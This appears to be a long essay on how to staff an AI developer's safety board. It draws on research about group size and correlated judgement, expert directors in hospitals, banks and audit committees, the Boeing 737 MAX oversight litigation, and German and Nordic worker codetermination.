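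Correlation is a bigger limit on what extra experts can add. Fifteen experts who share the bad source are right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for five, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 70%. Adding ten independent lay members to the original five experts would help about as much, raising accuracy to 69%. The lay members can't help more because the experts vote as a bloc whenever they follow the source. When the bloc is wrong, at least eight of the ten lay members have to be right to outvote it, which happens only 17% of the time.

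The same problem arises when a board estimates a quantity, such as the share of attacks that will get past a safeguard, by averaging its members' estimates. If each estimate has the same variance (a measure of how widely it scatters) and each pair of estimates has correlation *r*, then

variance of the average = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* × variance of one member's estimate

The formula comes from adding the *n* members' own variances to the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between pairs, each *r* times as large, and dividing by *n*². With independent members, going from five to fifteen cuts the variance of the average from 0.20 to 0.07 of a single member's. With *r* = 0.5, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.53, and it can never fall below 0.50, the figure for two independent members. The formula also leaves out any error that all members share, so if they all underestimate the danger by half, the average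 does too.

The value of 0.5 is an illustration, like the percentages above. A company could roughly estimate the real figure by giving its candidates twenty old cases with known outcomes, asking them to answer privately, and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. A strong candidate who makes the same mistakes as the existing members may add less than a slightly weaker one who makes different mistakes.

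### Why small groups can do better

When members share a source of information, adding members may not improve a group's accuracy and can even reduce it. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals that choose between two options, such as two places to feed, by majority vote. Each animal follows either a cue it observes independently or a cue that gives every animal the same information. Accuracy keeps rising with group size only if, on average, more than half the members both follow the independent cue and read it correctly. Otherwise, a very large group is right as often as the shared cue is, even if only a minority follows that cue.

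On a hypothetical board, each member relies on her own evidence half the time, and it is right 75% of the time. Otherwise she follows a shared source that is right only half the time. Unlike the experts above, the members choose separately whether to follow it. One member alone is right 62.5% of the time, a board of three 63.7%, a board of five 63.0% and a board of fifteen only 58%. A huge board would be right about half the time. In a group of three or five, most members sometimes happen to rely on their own evidence. In a large group that hardly ever happens, so when the shared source is wrong, the board is nearly always wrong too.

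Kao and Couzin found that larger groups were always more accurate in only 31% of the combinations of cues and behaviour in this model. That figure describes the values they considered, not how often this happens in real situations, and they had no human subjects. Still, the mechanism requires only a shared source of information and a majority vote, and a safety board usually has both.

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018) found another reason to prefer small groups, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). A committee faces many questions over time. Most are easy, but on a few surprising ones the typical member is wrong. An earlier abstract, *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, gives two conditions under which a moderate size often does best: easy questions must be more common than hard ones, and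 members must beat chance on the easy ones by more than they fall short of it on the hard ones. Suppose members are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, and that four questions in five are easy:

| Members | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
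| 15 | almost 100% | 21.3% | 84.3% |

Five members already get nearly all the easy questions right, so adding ten more barely helps with those and makes the group less accurate on the hard ones. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic worked on the study, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly selected members. That range comes from simulations and mathematics, and would change with the mix of questions. In this example, fifteen members do only 1.4 points worse overall than five, which is too small a difference to justify turning away a useful member. The gap on hard questions is about ten points, and it probably matters more for safety, because the company is likely to release a dangerous system if most of the board misses the danger.

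### Choosing a few good judges

An expert's good record is partly luck, which is a reason to fill five seats rather than rely on the one expert with the best record. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists who forecast the American economy for the second half of 2005. For the following six months, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

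The same researchers tested a compromise in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). They ranked judges by past performance and averaged the opinions of only the top few, which reduced the effect of choosing someone who had just been lucky. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, select crowds of five were accurate in a wide range of settings. However, in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Soll recommends the method mainly when there are 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people to choose from. A frontier AI developer may have a dozen independent candidates, few of whom have made a prediction about AI that anyone later checked.

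*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) suggests judging people by how much they add to the group's accuracy. Among 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, weighting forecasters by this contribution gave better forecasts than weighting them equally or by individual performance. This is a good test of a sixth or seventh board member, who may have an impressive record and still tell the others nothing new. It requires data, which a developer could start collecting by asking members to write down what they expect from each round of testing before they see the results.

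### Committees that set interest rates

Some of the best experimental evidence on committees comes from research on monetary policy. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan examined whether groups decide more slowly than individuals. In one experiment, 100 students, mostly from Princeton, watched a computer draw balls from an electronic urn. The urn began with equal numbers of red and blue balls, then switched at a random moment to a 70–30 mix, and the students had to guess which colour was now more common. They played alone and in groups of five.

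The groups guessed correctly 89.3% of the time, and individuals 84.3%. Groups needed about as many draws as individuals before they guessed, although they probably took more time. Groups that needed a majority and groups that had to be unanimous were almost equally accurate, because once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along. The groups' lead shrank to 2.9 percentage points when Blinder and Morgan left out the early rounds, in which students were still learning the game.

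Five points is much less than Condorcet's formula predicts. If five people are each right 84.3% of the time and make independent errors, their majority should be right 97% of the time. But all five students in a group watched the same balls, so when a mostly red urn happened to produce a run of blue, it misled all of them. Blinder and Morgan calculated that even a perfect strategy could average at most 89.25 points out of 100 in this game, and the groups averaged 86.8. The groups were already close to that limit, so another ten students at the same screen could hardly have improved the score. A safety board whose members already make nearly full use of the same evidence would benefit more from another test than from another member.

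The second experiment gave students control of interest rates in a simple model of the economy. They had to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% after a shock that they couldn't see directly. Groups of five scored 88.3 out of 100, and individuals 85.3. *Are two heads better than one?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2005) reports that the skill of a group's average, median or best player doesn't explain how well the group did, so something in the discussion seems to have helped. In *Committees versus individuals*, a Bank of England experiment with students at the London School of Economics, part of the committees' advantage came from cancelling out bad moves. A significant further part seemed to come from members learning from each other, which Condorcet's formula doesn't include.

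*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) then compared groups of four with groups of eight, using 252 students at Berkeley. The larger groups scored 2.3 points higher, partly because they happened to have better players. After adjusting for the members' average ability, the gap was 1.3 points, and the evidence for it was weak. After also adjusting for the larger groups' better chance of including a star player, the gap was about one point and no longer statistically significant. The larger groups' main advantage was that they changed the interest rate slightly less often, which helped because each change lost points. Doubling the number of seats therefore improved scores very little, though extra members have little to contribute to a task in which everybody sees the same screen. Blinder and Morgan think that the benefit of adding members would diminish more slowly on a committee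 whose members specialise.

Real central bank committees have a median of about seven members, according to a survey by Erhart and Vasquez-Paz that Blinder and Morgan cite, and most have between five and ten. These sizes only show what central banks have chosen. In *Too Many Cooks?* (2008), Berger and Nitsch compared committees in more than 30 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that inflation was lowest where the committee had about seven to ten members. But countries choose the size of their committees, so low inflation may have had other causes. Most of the research on company boards has the same weakness.

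The number of seats can also overstate how many people are deciding. A nine-member safety board that always follows its chair is only as accurate as its chair. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, carried about as much weight as those of all the other members of its interest-rate committee combined. At the Bank of England, by contrast, members vote individually and have outvoted the governor.

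### Can diverse problem solvers beat the best ones?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for variety. Their groups search for a solution instead of voting. In the simulation, they look for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver tries three step lengths in order. A solver with steps of 2, 5 and 11 checks two places ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then checks five places ahead, and so on until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. The next solver starts from where the previous one stopped.

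Hong and Page compared a group of the ten solvers who did best alone with a group of ten picked at random. The random group finished about two points higher on average. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The proof assumes that no solver can always find the best solution alone, but that whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one solver can improve it.

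The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this theorem has almost no content. A large enough random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so by assumption somebody in it can always improve a solution that isn't the best. The other group, picked from an enormous pool, consists of copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. She also pointed out that the theorem needed a further assumption to be true, and she thought the random group's success in the simulation came from randomness instead of diversity.

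Singer defended Hong and Page on the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that diversity does explain the simulation's result if it is measured properly. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), by Grim, Singer and colleagues, is more useful for choosing a board. In the original simulation, the values around the ring are random, so a solver who does well on one problem has no particular advantage on the next, and being "best" doesn't mean much. When the researchers made the problems less random, so that skill carried over from one to another, groups of the best performers could outperform the other groups.

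Thompson seems right that a company can't use the theorem to decide whom to appoint. The simulation supports a more modest point, that similar experts get stuck in similar places. This is most relevant to the people who test a model, because an attempt to get past a safeguard either works or fails, everyone can see which, and the next tester can build on it. A developer should therefore want testers who try different things. Board members who disagree about whether the tests were thorough enough have no comparable way to find out who is right. Diversity in the simulation also means different methods, which a company can't infer from people's backgrounds. A former bank fraud investigator and a machine learning researcher may look for different weaknesses even if they grew up on the same street.

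### Which safety decisions have a right answer

Condorcet's theorem makes sense only if one of the options is correct regardless of how the group votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Of the four kinds of decision a safety board makes, judgments of fact fit this assumption best. For example, whether a filter stops 99.9% of attacks doesn't depend on what the board thinks.

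Checking management often involves a question of fact too, such as whether an executive's summary left out a failed test. Members who have read only the summary can't reliably answer that by voting, however many of them there are. One member who obtains the full report can, so a right to see documents helps the board more than extra votes do. An emergency decision may also depend on a fact, but there is seldom time for a majority vote.

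Condorcet's jury theorem is harder to apply to decisions about how much risk to tolerate. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem could still apply if they do, or even if a society has already settled on a standard. But there is no agreed standard for how much risk an AI developer may impose on strangers, so we can't tell whether a particular member is right about it 60% of the time or 40%. A company therefore can't justify fifteen seats, or five, by claiming that a board of that size gets this question right more often.

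A vote on whether a model is "safe enough" mixes a question of fact with one of risk tolerance. The board can separate these by first agreeing on the highest failure rate it will accept, then voting on whether the model stays below that rate. The second vote has a right answer, and an extra member who brings her own evidence can help the board find it.

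## How much technical expertise to require

A board is unlikely to judge a model's failure rate correctly unless some members can tell a good test from a bad one. The law does not require such members. As Gesser, Juergens and Regner explain in *Board Oversight of AI*, Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, if the company chose those experts with reasonable care. A board of lawyers and investors could approve every release on the chief scientist's word and probably never lose a lawsuit. This legal protection would not help people harmed by a model that the chief scientist had wrongly judged safe.

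### What an expert member can do that an adviser cannot

Suppose testers report, in a summary for the board, that they found no sign that a new model could carry out a long cyberattack on its own. A board without experts hires an adviser and asks her whether the results are sound, but not whether any tests are missing. She checks the method, finds no errors and says yes. An expert member who reads the same summary might ask how long the longest test ran. If it ran for two hours and real attacks take days, the results are sound but provide very little evidence about long attacks.

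An expert member can also follow up on the answer. If the head of testing replies that longer tests cost too much, the expert may know roughly what they cost and whether other developers run them. If she reads in the summary that the remaining risk is "low", she can refuse to vote until the board sees a failure rate. An adviser could recommend the same delay, but she has no vote, may not be in the meeting when the board decides, and probably hopes the company will hire her again.

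Advisers also have advantages over expert members. A board can hire a virologist for the one release that needs her, and she can spend three weeks on a question that a part-time member could study for only an afternoon. Her knowledge is also more likely to be current, because a member who gives up research to avoid conflicts of interest soon falls behind. Expert members are often most useful for choosing advisers and deciding what to ask them.

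### Which kinds of expertise

"AI expert" is too vague a description for any of these seats. Someone who spent ten years building software that recommends films may never have tried to make a language model misbehave. A safety board might need knowledge from six fields:

| Field | What a member from this field can judge | A question she might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model evaluation | Whether the tests measure what the company claims | How hard did the testers try to bring out the model's full ability? |
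| Alignment | Whether good behaviour in tests will last after release | What might the training have rewarded by accident? |
| Computer security | Whether outsiders could steal the model, or the model could get out of its test environment | Who can copy the model, and would anyone notice? |
| Biology | How far the model would help somebody make a biological weapon | Does the model help with the steps that usually defeat a novice? |
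| Safety engineering | Whether one fault could disable several safeguards | If this filter fails, what stops the request next? |
| Audit | Whether the evidence supports management's report | Can we see the original records for these three results? |

Few people know more than two of these fields well. The safety engineer and the auditor don't need a background in AI, though they would have to learn something about it. Someone who has spent a career preventing explosions at chemical plants already knows how separate safeguards can fail together, and there are many more such people than specialists in testing frontier models.

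### Doctors on hospital boards

Hospitals provide some of the most relevant evidence on expert directors, because researchers can compare boards by quality of care instead of profit. *Clinicians on the board* (Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas, 2013) examines English hospital trusts, public bodies that each run one or more hospitals under a board of directors. It uses 240 annual observations from between 2006 and 2009 to compare the share of directors who were doctors with the regulator's rating of the trust's services, from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent).

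In their model, an otherwise typical trust had a 22.8% chance of the top rating if doctors made up 8.3% of its board, and a 30.2% chance if they made up 18.2%. The typical board had about twelve members, so this is roughly the difference between one doctor and two. Nurses and other health professionals had no statistically significant effect on the ratings.

Veronesi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used death rates instead of the ratings, which relied heavily on hospitals' assessments of themselves and may have reflected doctors' skill at filling in the forms. The link also remained when they compared ratings with the previous year's board, in case successful hospitals found it easier to recruit doctors as directors.

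A hospital with money to spare might still both attract doctors to its board and treat patients better, which the researchers could not control for. In *Does clinical management improve efficiency?*, the same team found that trusts with more doctors on the board also had better ratings for financial management. This may be because doctors know where a hospital wastes money, or because well-run hospitals happen to have more doctors on their boards. The estimate behind the 30.2% figure is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

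A bigger problem in applying this evidence to a safety board is that most of these clinicians held executive posts, such as medical director, and so worked for the hospital they helped to oversee. Medical News Today reports that 48% of 142 trusts studied in early 2013 had no non-executive director with a medical or nursing background. The hospital results therefore support having board members who know the work, but they provide little evidence on whether outsiders with the same training would help as much.

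### Accountants on audit committees

The work of a company's audit committee, which checks management's accounts, is closer to what a safety board does. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, cite two studies of these committees. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies corrected their published earnings less often if a committee member had a professional qualification in accounting or financial analysis. DeFond, Hann and Hu found that investors reacted well when a company appointed somebody with accounting knowledge to the committee, but not when it appointed another kind of financial expert. Investors apparently thought a member's expertise had to match the committee's work.

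American law is less strict about who counts as an expert. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, makes listed companies disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert. The original proposal would have counted only accountants and people with direct accounting experience. Businesses objected that there were too few such people, and the final definition was much broader. According to an analysis that Güner and colleagues cite, roughly 30% of boards among America's hundred largest companies then named an expert with a looser connection to accounting. Some were bankers or investors, some had only supervised a finance department, and some had no discernible professional experience in finance. A developer that promises to appoint "an AI expert" could easily choose someone with a similarly loose connection to AI.

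### Whether outsiders can learn enough

An independent director may not be able to learn enough about a company to be useful. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) tested this using the same wave of regulation, which required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Many companies therefore had to add outsiders. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about, and got worse at companies that were hard to learn about.

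The researchers measured that cost by how many stock analysts followed a company, how wrong the analysts' earnings forecasts were and how much the forecasts differed. In a 2007 draft, they estimated that raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points increased return on assets by about 2.9 points at the companies that were easiest to understand and reduced it by about 3.9 points at the hardest. Ten percentage points is one seat on a board of ten, and it is hard to believe that one seat matters so much, though the direction of the effects is more credible.

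Outsiders probably find it hard to learn about an AI developer, because much of the important evidence comes from tests on unreleased models. The result from Duchin and colleagues is a reason to worry about the White House Accord, which requires only independence. Their study did not cover expertise, though, and forecasting a company's earnings differs from judging its safeguards. A committee of independent members who can't follow the work might be worse than one with fewer outsiders. Expertise should help an outsider learn what is going on, but only if the company lets her see the evidence.

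### Financial experts on bank boards

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. After the crisis, however, many people blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks were doing.

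Their 2010 working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covers banks with more than $1 billion in assets. These banks' share prices fell by 40% on average in 2007 and 2008. If the proportion of financial experts on a bank's board was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between banks) higher, its share price fell by about a further 5%. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for factors such as each bank's property lending, but it persisted among the larger banks. Large banks with more experts also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses.

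These experts may have understood the risks well. Because governments insure bank deposits and often rescue large banks, the public covers part of the loss if a risky bet fails, while shareholders keep the profit if it succeeds. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders has a good reason to approve the bet. Banks with more experts did have better share returns in 2006. Minton and colleagues also report that their results do not come from powerful chief executives choosing experts to rubber-stamp risky plans.

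An AI developer's stockholders are in a similar position, because much of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers. An expert who sees her job as serving the stockholders could use her knowledge to work out how much danger the company can get away with. Expertise helps a board pursue its goals, so it improves safety only if the members want safety.

The experts may not have caused the extra risk. Banks with an appetite for risk may have preferred directors with a background in finance. The study also defined experts very broadly. It included business professors, and about a third of the experts had finance jobs at companies outside the financial industry. The finance chief of a retailer may know little about how a bank fails. Minton and colleagues acknowledge that Fernandes and Fich, who instead counted directors' years of experience in banking, got very different results.

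Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009 and found that those whose supervisors had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Someone who has successfully built several AI models might be overconfident too.

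In the 2010 paper, American banks with a larger share of independent directors had steadier share prices, while those with more financial experts had more volatile ones. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to ask for both independence and expertise.

### Experts with something to gain

Güner and colleagues (2008) show how outside interests can affect an expert's advice. They studied 282 large American companies outside the financial industry from 1988 to 2001 and found that companies raised more outside finance after commercial bankers joined their boards, but the money went to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. A bank likes to lend to a company that is sure to repay, even if the company has no good use for the loan.

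The effect depended on directors whose own banks lent to the company. Investment bankers, who earn fees from takeovers and bond sales, were associated with worse deals. Companies with one on the board lost 1% more of their value in the five days around a takeover bid. But they seemed to pay lower fees on bond sales, unless the director's own bank handled the sale.

The evidence on commercial bankers is stronger, because the researchers could use a banking crisis that left fewer bankers available for boards in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They had no comparable test for investment bankers, whom a company may appoint because it already wants to make acquisitions.

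Financial experts without such conflicts had little measurable effect, good or bad. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes expertise will transform a board, but the study covered decisions about loans, acquisitions and executive pay, and the result may not apply to decisions about safety. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the conflicted banker might be a member whose employer sells the developer computing power and earns more if the developer keeps training larger models. A member with shares in a rival might instead gain from a delay.

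### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts the cost to Boeing at about $22.5 billion as of 2020. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case against them go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that she dismissed the claims against the officers.

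According to the complaint, before the crashes no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and no procedure required management to report on it to the board. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the judge found two allegations strong enough to proceed. The stockholders alleged that the directors had set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second.

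At that stage, a judge assumes the complaint is true. The directors objected in their *Motion for Clarification* that she had seen only a partial record. The case ended in a settlement, so no trial tested the allegations.

Boeing's board included people who knew about aircraft. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Any of them could have understood that new flight-control software relied on a single sensor, if somebody had told them. The main problem seems to have been poor reporting to the board. A lack of safety expertise may also have played some part, because running an airline is not the same as investigating how aircraft fail, and a safety engineer might have demanded regular reports before management offered them.

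After the second crash, Boeing's board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety and added John Richardson, a retired admiral who had once run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Zurn approved the settlement in February 2022 (*Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). Under its terms, insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The company agreed to add another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsman to hear concerns from employees who certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf.

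Even after these changes, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. One accident can't show that the new directors made no difference, but a safety engineer on the board can act on a missing bolt only if reports of it reach the board from the factory.

Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) place the *Boeing* ruling in a series of recent Delaware cases about oversight. The most useful comparison is *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), because that board had plenty of expertise. Stockholders alleged that the directors of a small drug company had ignored signs that managers were overstating trial results for its most important cancer drug. The judge let the claim proceed, partly because directors with so much industry experience would have understood the trial's rules. If the complaint was right, these directors had the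 information and the training to interpret it, and still did nothing.

### The case against a designated AI expert

In April 2026, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, listed several problems with appointing an AI expert to a company's board. Few people have deep knowledge of AI and are qualified to be directors of a listed company. Those few may own shares in AI companies or do business with AI vendors. The other directors may defer to an expert, challenge management less and stop learning about AI themselves. Gesser and colleagues still thought a company should appoint a good candidate if it found one.

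A commentator at The D&O Diary goes further and argues that each board seat given to a specialist leaves one fewer for somebody who knows what it takes for the company to succeed. Over the years, people have urged boards to add specialists in cybersecurity, the environment, supply chains and much else.

These arguments make sense for most companies, but clearly not for frontier AI developers. Gesser and colleagues say that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert on the board at only a very small percentage of companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are surely among them. An AI expert on a supermarket's board may take the place of somebody who understands supermarkets, but an AI expert on a developer's board understands the company's main product.

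Other members may still defer to a board's technical experts, but a board without an expert also defers, usually to the executive who presents the results. Deferring to an independent expert is better, as long as the question is in her field. If the board's only expert is a biologist, the others may see her as the technical member and follow her on computer security too, where she might know no more than they do.

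A second expert helps, because the two can disagree in front of the other board members, who then have to think about who is right. This works less well if both experts learned their methods in the same laboratory and tend to make the same mistakes.

Companies make the shortage of candidates worse by looking for a security researcher who has also sat on corporate boards. Other members can provide the boardroom experience, and a safety board can teach a researcher how a board works faster than a retired chief executive could learn to interpret an evaluation.

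### How to fill the expert seats

No study has tested how many experts a safety board needs, so the numbers in this procedure are a judgment.

1. List the decisions the board expects to take over the next year, with the questions of fact behind each. A board that approves releases needs more expertise than one that receives a quarterly report.
2. Give a field a seat if its questions come up at nearly every release, and hire advisers for the rest. At a frontier developer, model evaluation and computer security should have seats. Alignment needs one too if the company runs agents that act for hours without supervision, though one person may be able to cover both alignment and evaluation. An adviser can usually cover biology.
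3. Appoint three experts to a board of seven, or four to a board of ten. At least two should be able to read a full evaluation report without help, and they should come from different employers. One of the others can be a safety engineer or an auditor from another industry. This leaves most of the seats for people with other knowledge or a claim to be heard.
4. Test the candidates. Give each of them an old evaluation report with one important test removed, and ask what is missing. This takes an afternoon, and a good answer is better evidence than a famous employer.
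5. Ask every candidate for a written list of ties to the developer, its rivals and its suppliers. The list should cover shares and options, jobs and consulting fees over the past five years, research grants, free computing power and any talks about a future job. It should include close family.
6. Turn down anyone who would make money from a release. A former employee can serve once she has sold her shares, but the company should publish her past job along with her other ties. A member whose outside employer stands to gain from a particular decision should leave the room for it.
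7. Publish which field each expert covers. If the company can't find a suitable security expert by January, it should leave the seat empty, say so, and let the board hire an adviser in the meantime. It should not give the title to a director who once supervised an IT department.

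## Whether to give workers seats

Three experts on a board of seven leave four seats to fill, and the developer's own employees have a good claim to one of them. Employees see every day how the company tests its models, while an outside director may visit a few times a year. Many European countries give employees a legal right to elect some of a company's board members, which is called codetermination. Economists have compared companies with and without it, but they have mostly looked at wages and profits, so their results are more useful for judging the cost of a worker's seat than its effect on safety.

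### How codetermination works in Germany

In large German companies, employees elect part of the supervisory board that oversees the executives. Their share depends mainly on the size of the workforce:

| Company | Employees' share of the seats | Who wins if the two sides disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | The shareholders' side, which has twice as many votes |
| More than 2,000 employees | One half | The shareholders' side, if it holds the chair, because the chair has a casting vote |
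| Coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Five of eleven seats | Whichever side wins over the eleventh member |

When employees fill one third of a supervisory board's seats, they elect their members directly by secret ballot. If they have only one or two seats, the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) requires those members to work for the company.

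The half-and-half boards come under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), which worker-participation.eu publishes in English. On a board of twelve, four of the six employee seats go to people who work for the company, including one from its senior staff. The other two go to trade union representatives, who may be outsiders. Unions nominate the candidates for these seats, but the company's employees elect them. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, the workforce normally elects delegates, who choose the employee board members.

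Shareholders have more power than employees despite having equal numbers on the board, so people often call this arrangement near-parity. Electing a chair takes two thirds of the board. If nobody gets that, the shareholders' side picks the chair and the employees' side picks the vice-chair. When a vote ties twice, the chair has a casting vote, which the vice-chair does not have. Shareholders who vote together can therefore win in the end, even on who runs the company. On that question, though, a committee with members from both sides must first look for a compromise. Employees get information, time to argue and the power to delay decisions.

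Only the coal and steel companies have real parity. By law, each side has four representatives and one further member, and the board also has an eleventh member (legal text at worker-participation.eu, 2024).

### Hansmann's objection and the reply to it

Henry Hansmann, a professor at Yale Law School, made the best-known argument against dividing control this way in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Owners who want different things take longer to decide and may settle on a bad compromise. Investors mostly want the same thing, a return on their money, but workers disagree with investors and with each other. A 60-year-old machinist may care most about the pension fund and a 25-year-old about pay, and if one of two factories has to close, the workers at each will want the other to close. Hansmann pointed out that worker-owned firms do best when the owners do similar jobs, as partners in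 a law firm do.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling were more pessimistic. In a 1979 passage that VoxEU quotes, they predicted that companies with codetermination would struggle to raise capital, and that the country would end up with less capital, fewer jobs and lower output. Economists call the mechanism "hold-up". Investors pay for a factory before it earns anything. Once it exists, workers with power on the board can demand a larger share of the earnings, so investors who expect this will build less.

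Defenders of codetermination reply that workers know things the board needs to know. IZA, a German labour economics research institute, lists better information flows among the possible benefits, along with longer-lasting jobs and promises each side can trust. Managers may keep bad news out of the board's papers, but a worker director who saw the problem herself can tell the other directors.

Hansmann's objection is weaker for a safety board than for a company's owners. One elected member out of seven can't take control, so the main drawback of her seat is some extra discussion. Most of a developer's owners also share an interest in revenue. If a safety board agrees quickly because all its members want the model to ship, it has skipped discussion it needed.

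### What happened to wages and profits

The early studies of German companies reached opposite conclusions. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) compared large listed companies on either side of the 2,000-employee threshold, where employees go from a third of the seats to half. Companies with evenly split boards traded at a discount of about 31%. Gorton and Schmid argued that employees were using their influence to protect jobs at the shareholders' expense. But on a board of twelve, employees go from four seats to six and shareholders can still outvote them, so it is hard to believe that the change wiped out nearly a third of a company's value.

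Larry Fauver and Michael Fuerst (2006) studied 786 listed German companies in 2003 and found that some employee representation was associated with a higher market value, particularly in industries where different parts of a company have to coordinate closely. They attributed this to employees' first-hand knowledge of operations. Besides having different boards, the companies in both studies differed in size, age and industry, which are difficult to control for, as the research on board size shows.

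A 1994 change in German law allowed a better comparison. Until then, nearly all stock corporations had to give employees a third of the board seats, however small the company was. The change abolished this rule for corporations founded after August 1994, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses this cutoff to compare the two groups. The compromise behind the change was reached within weeks, and the paper finds no sign that founders delayed registration to escape the rule. A company that registered in July 1994 should therefore be much like one that registered in September, apart from its board.

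Jäger and colleagues' main comparison covers corporations founded within two years of the cut-off. Wages were between 0.4% and 2.3% higher in companies with worker directors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These companies had more capital, whereas the hold-up argument predicts less. They also produced 2% to 8% more per worker, but were not clearly more or less profitable.

Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, studied records of about 1.5 million Norwegian workers and 128,000 firms from 2004 to 2014. People who moved to a firm with worker directors got a raise of about 4% compared with colleagues who moved between firms without them. When a firm's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% in firms without worker directors but only 0.2% in firms with them.

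Pay is higher and better protected at firms with worker directors, but these firms also tend to be larger and more unionised, and the advantages disappear once size and unionisation are taken into account. Wages did not jump at the firm size where Norwegian employees gain the right to board seats, although many more firms had worker directors above that size. Nor did wages change significantly in the years after a firm first gave its employees seats.

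A 1991 Finnish law gave employees of companies with at least 150 workers a right to representation. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, and followed both groups until 1997. They found that the law raised productivity and reduced layoffs, but had no effect on how many people left voluntarily. The 2024 version of the paper estimates that output per worker rose by about 7%, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 13%. The share of workers who left for unemployment or otherwise stopped working fell by about two percentage points a year.

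The result on layoffs is the more reliable of the two. Researchers who test many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, and when Harju and colleagues corrected for this, layoffs were the only outcome they listed as still clearly significant. The result also fits with worker representatives saying that avoiding layoffs is one of their main goals. But the law took effect during a deep recession, so the effect may be smaller in better times.

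### Why the effects are smaller than either side predicted

This is partly because the later studies use better comparisons. They rely on a reform or a legal threshold to separate the effect of worker seats from the effect of being a large, old or unionised company. In the Norwegian study, a 4% pay advantage disappears when the same data are analysed with a better comparison.

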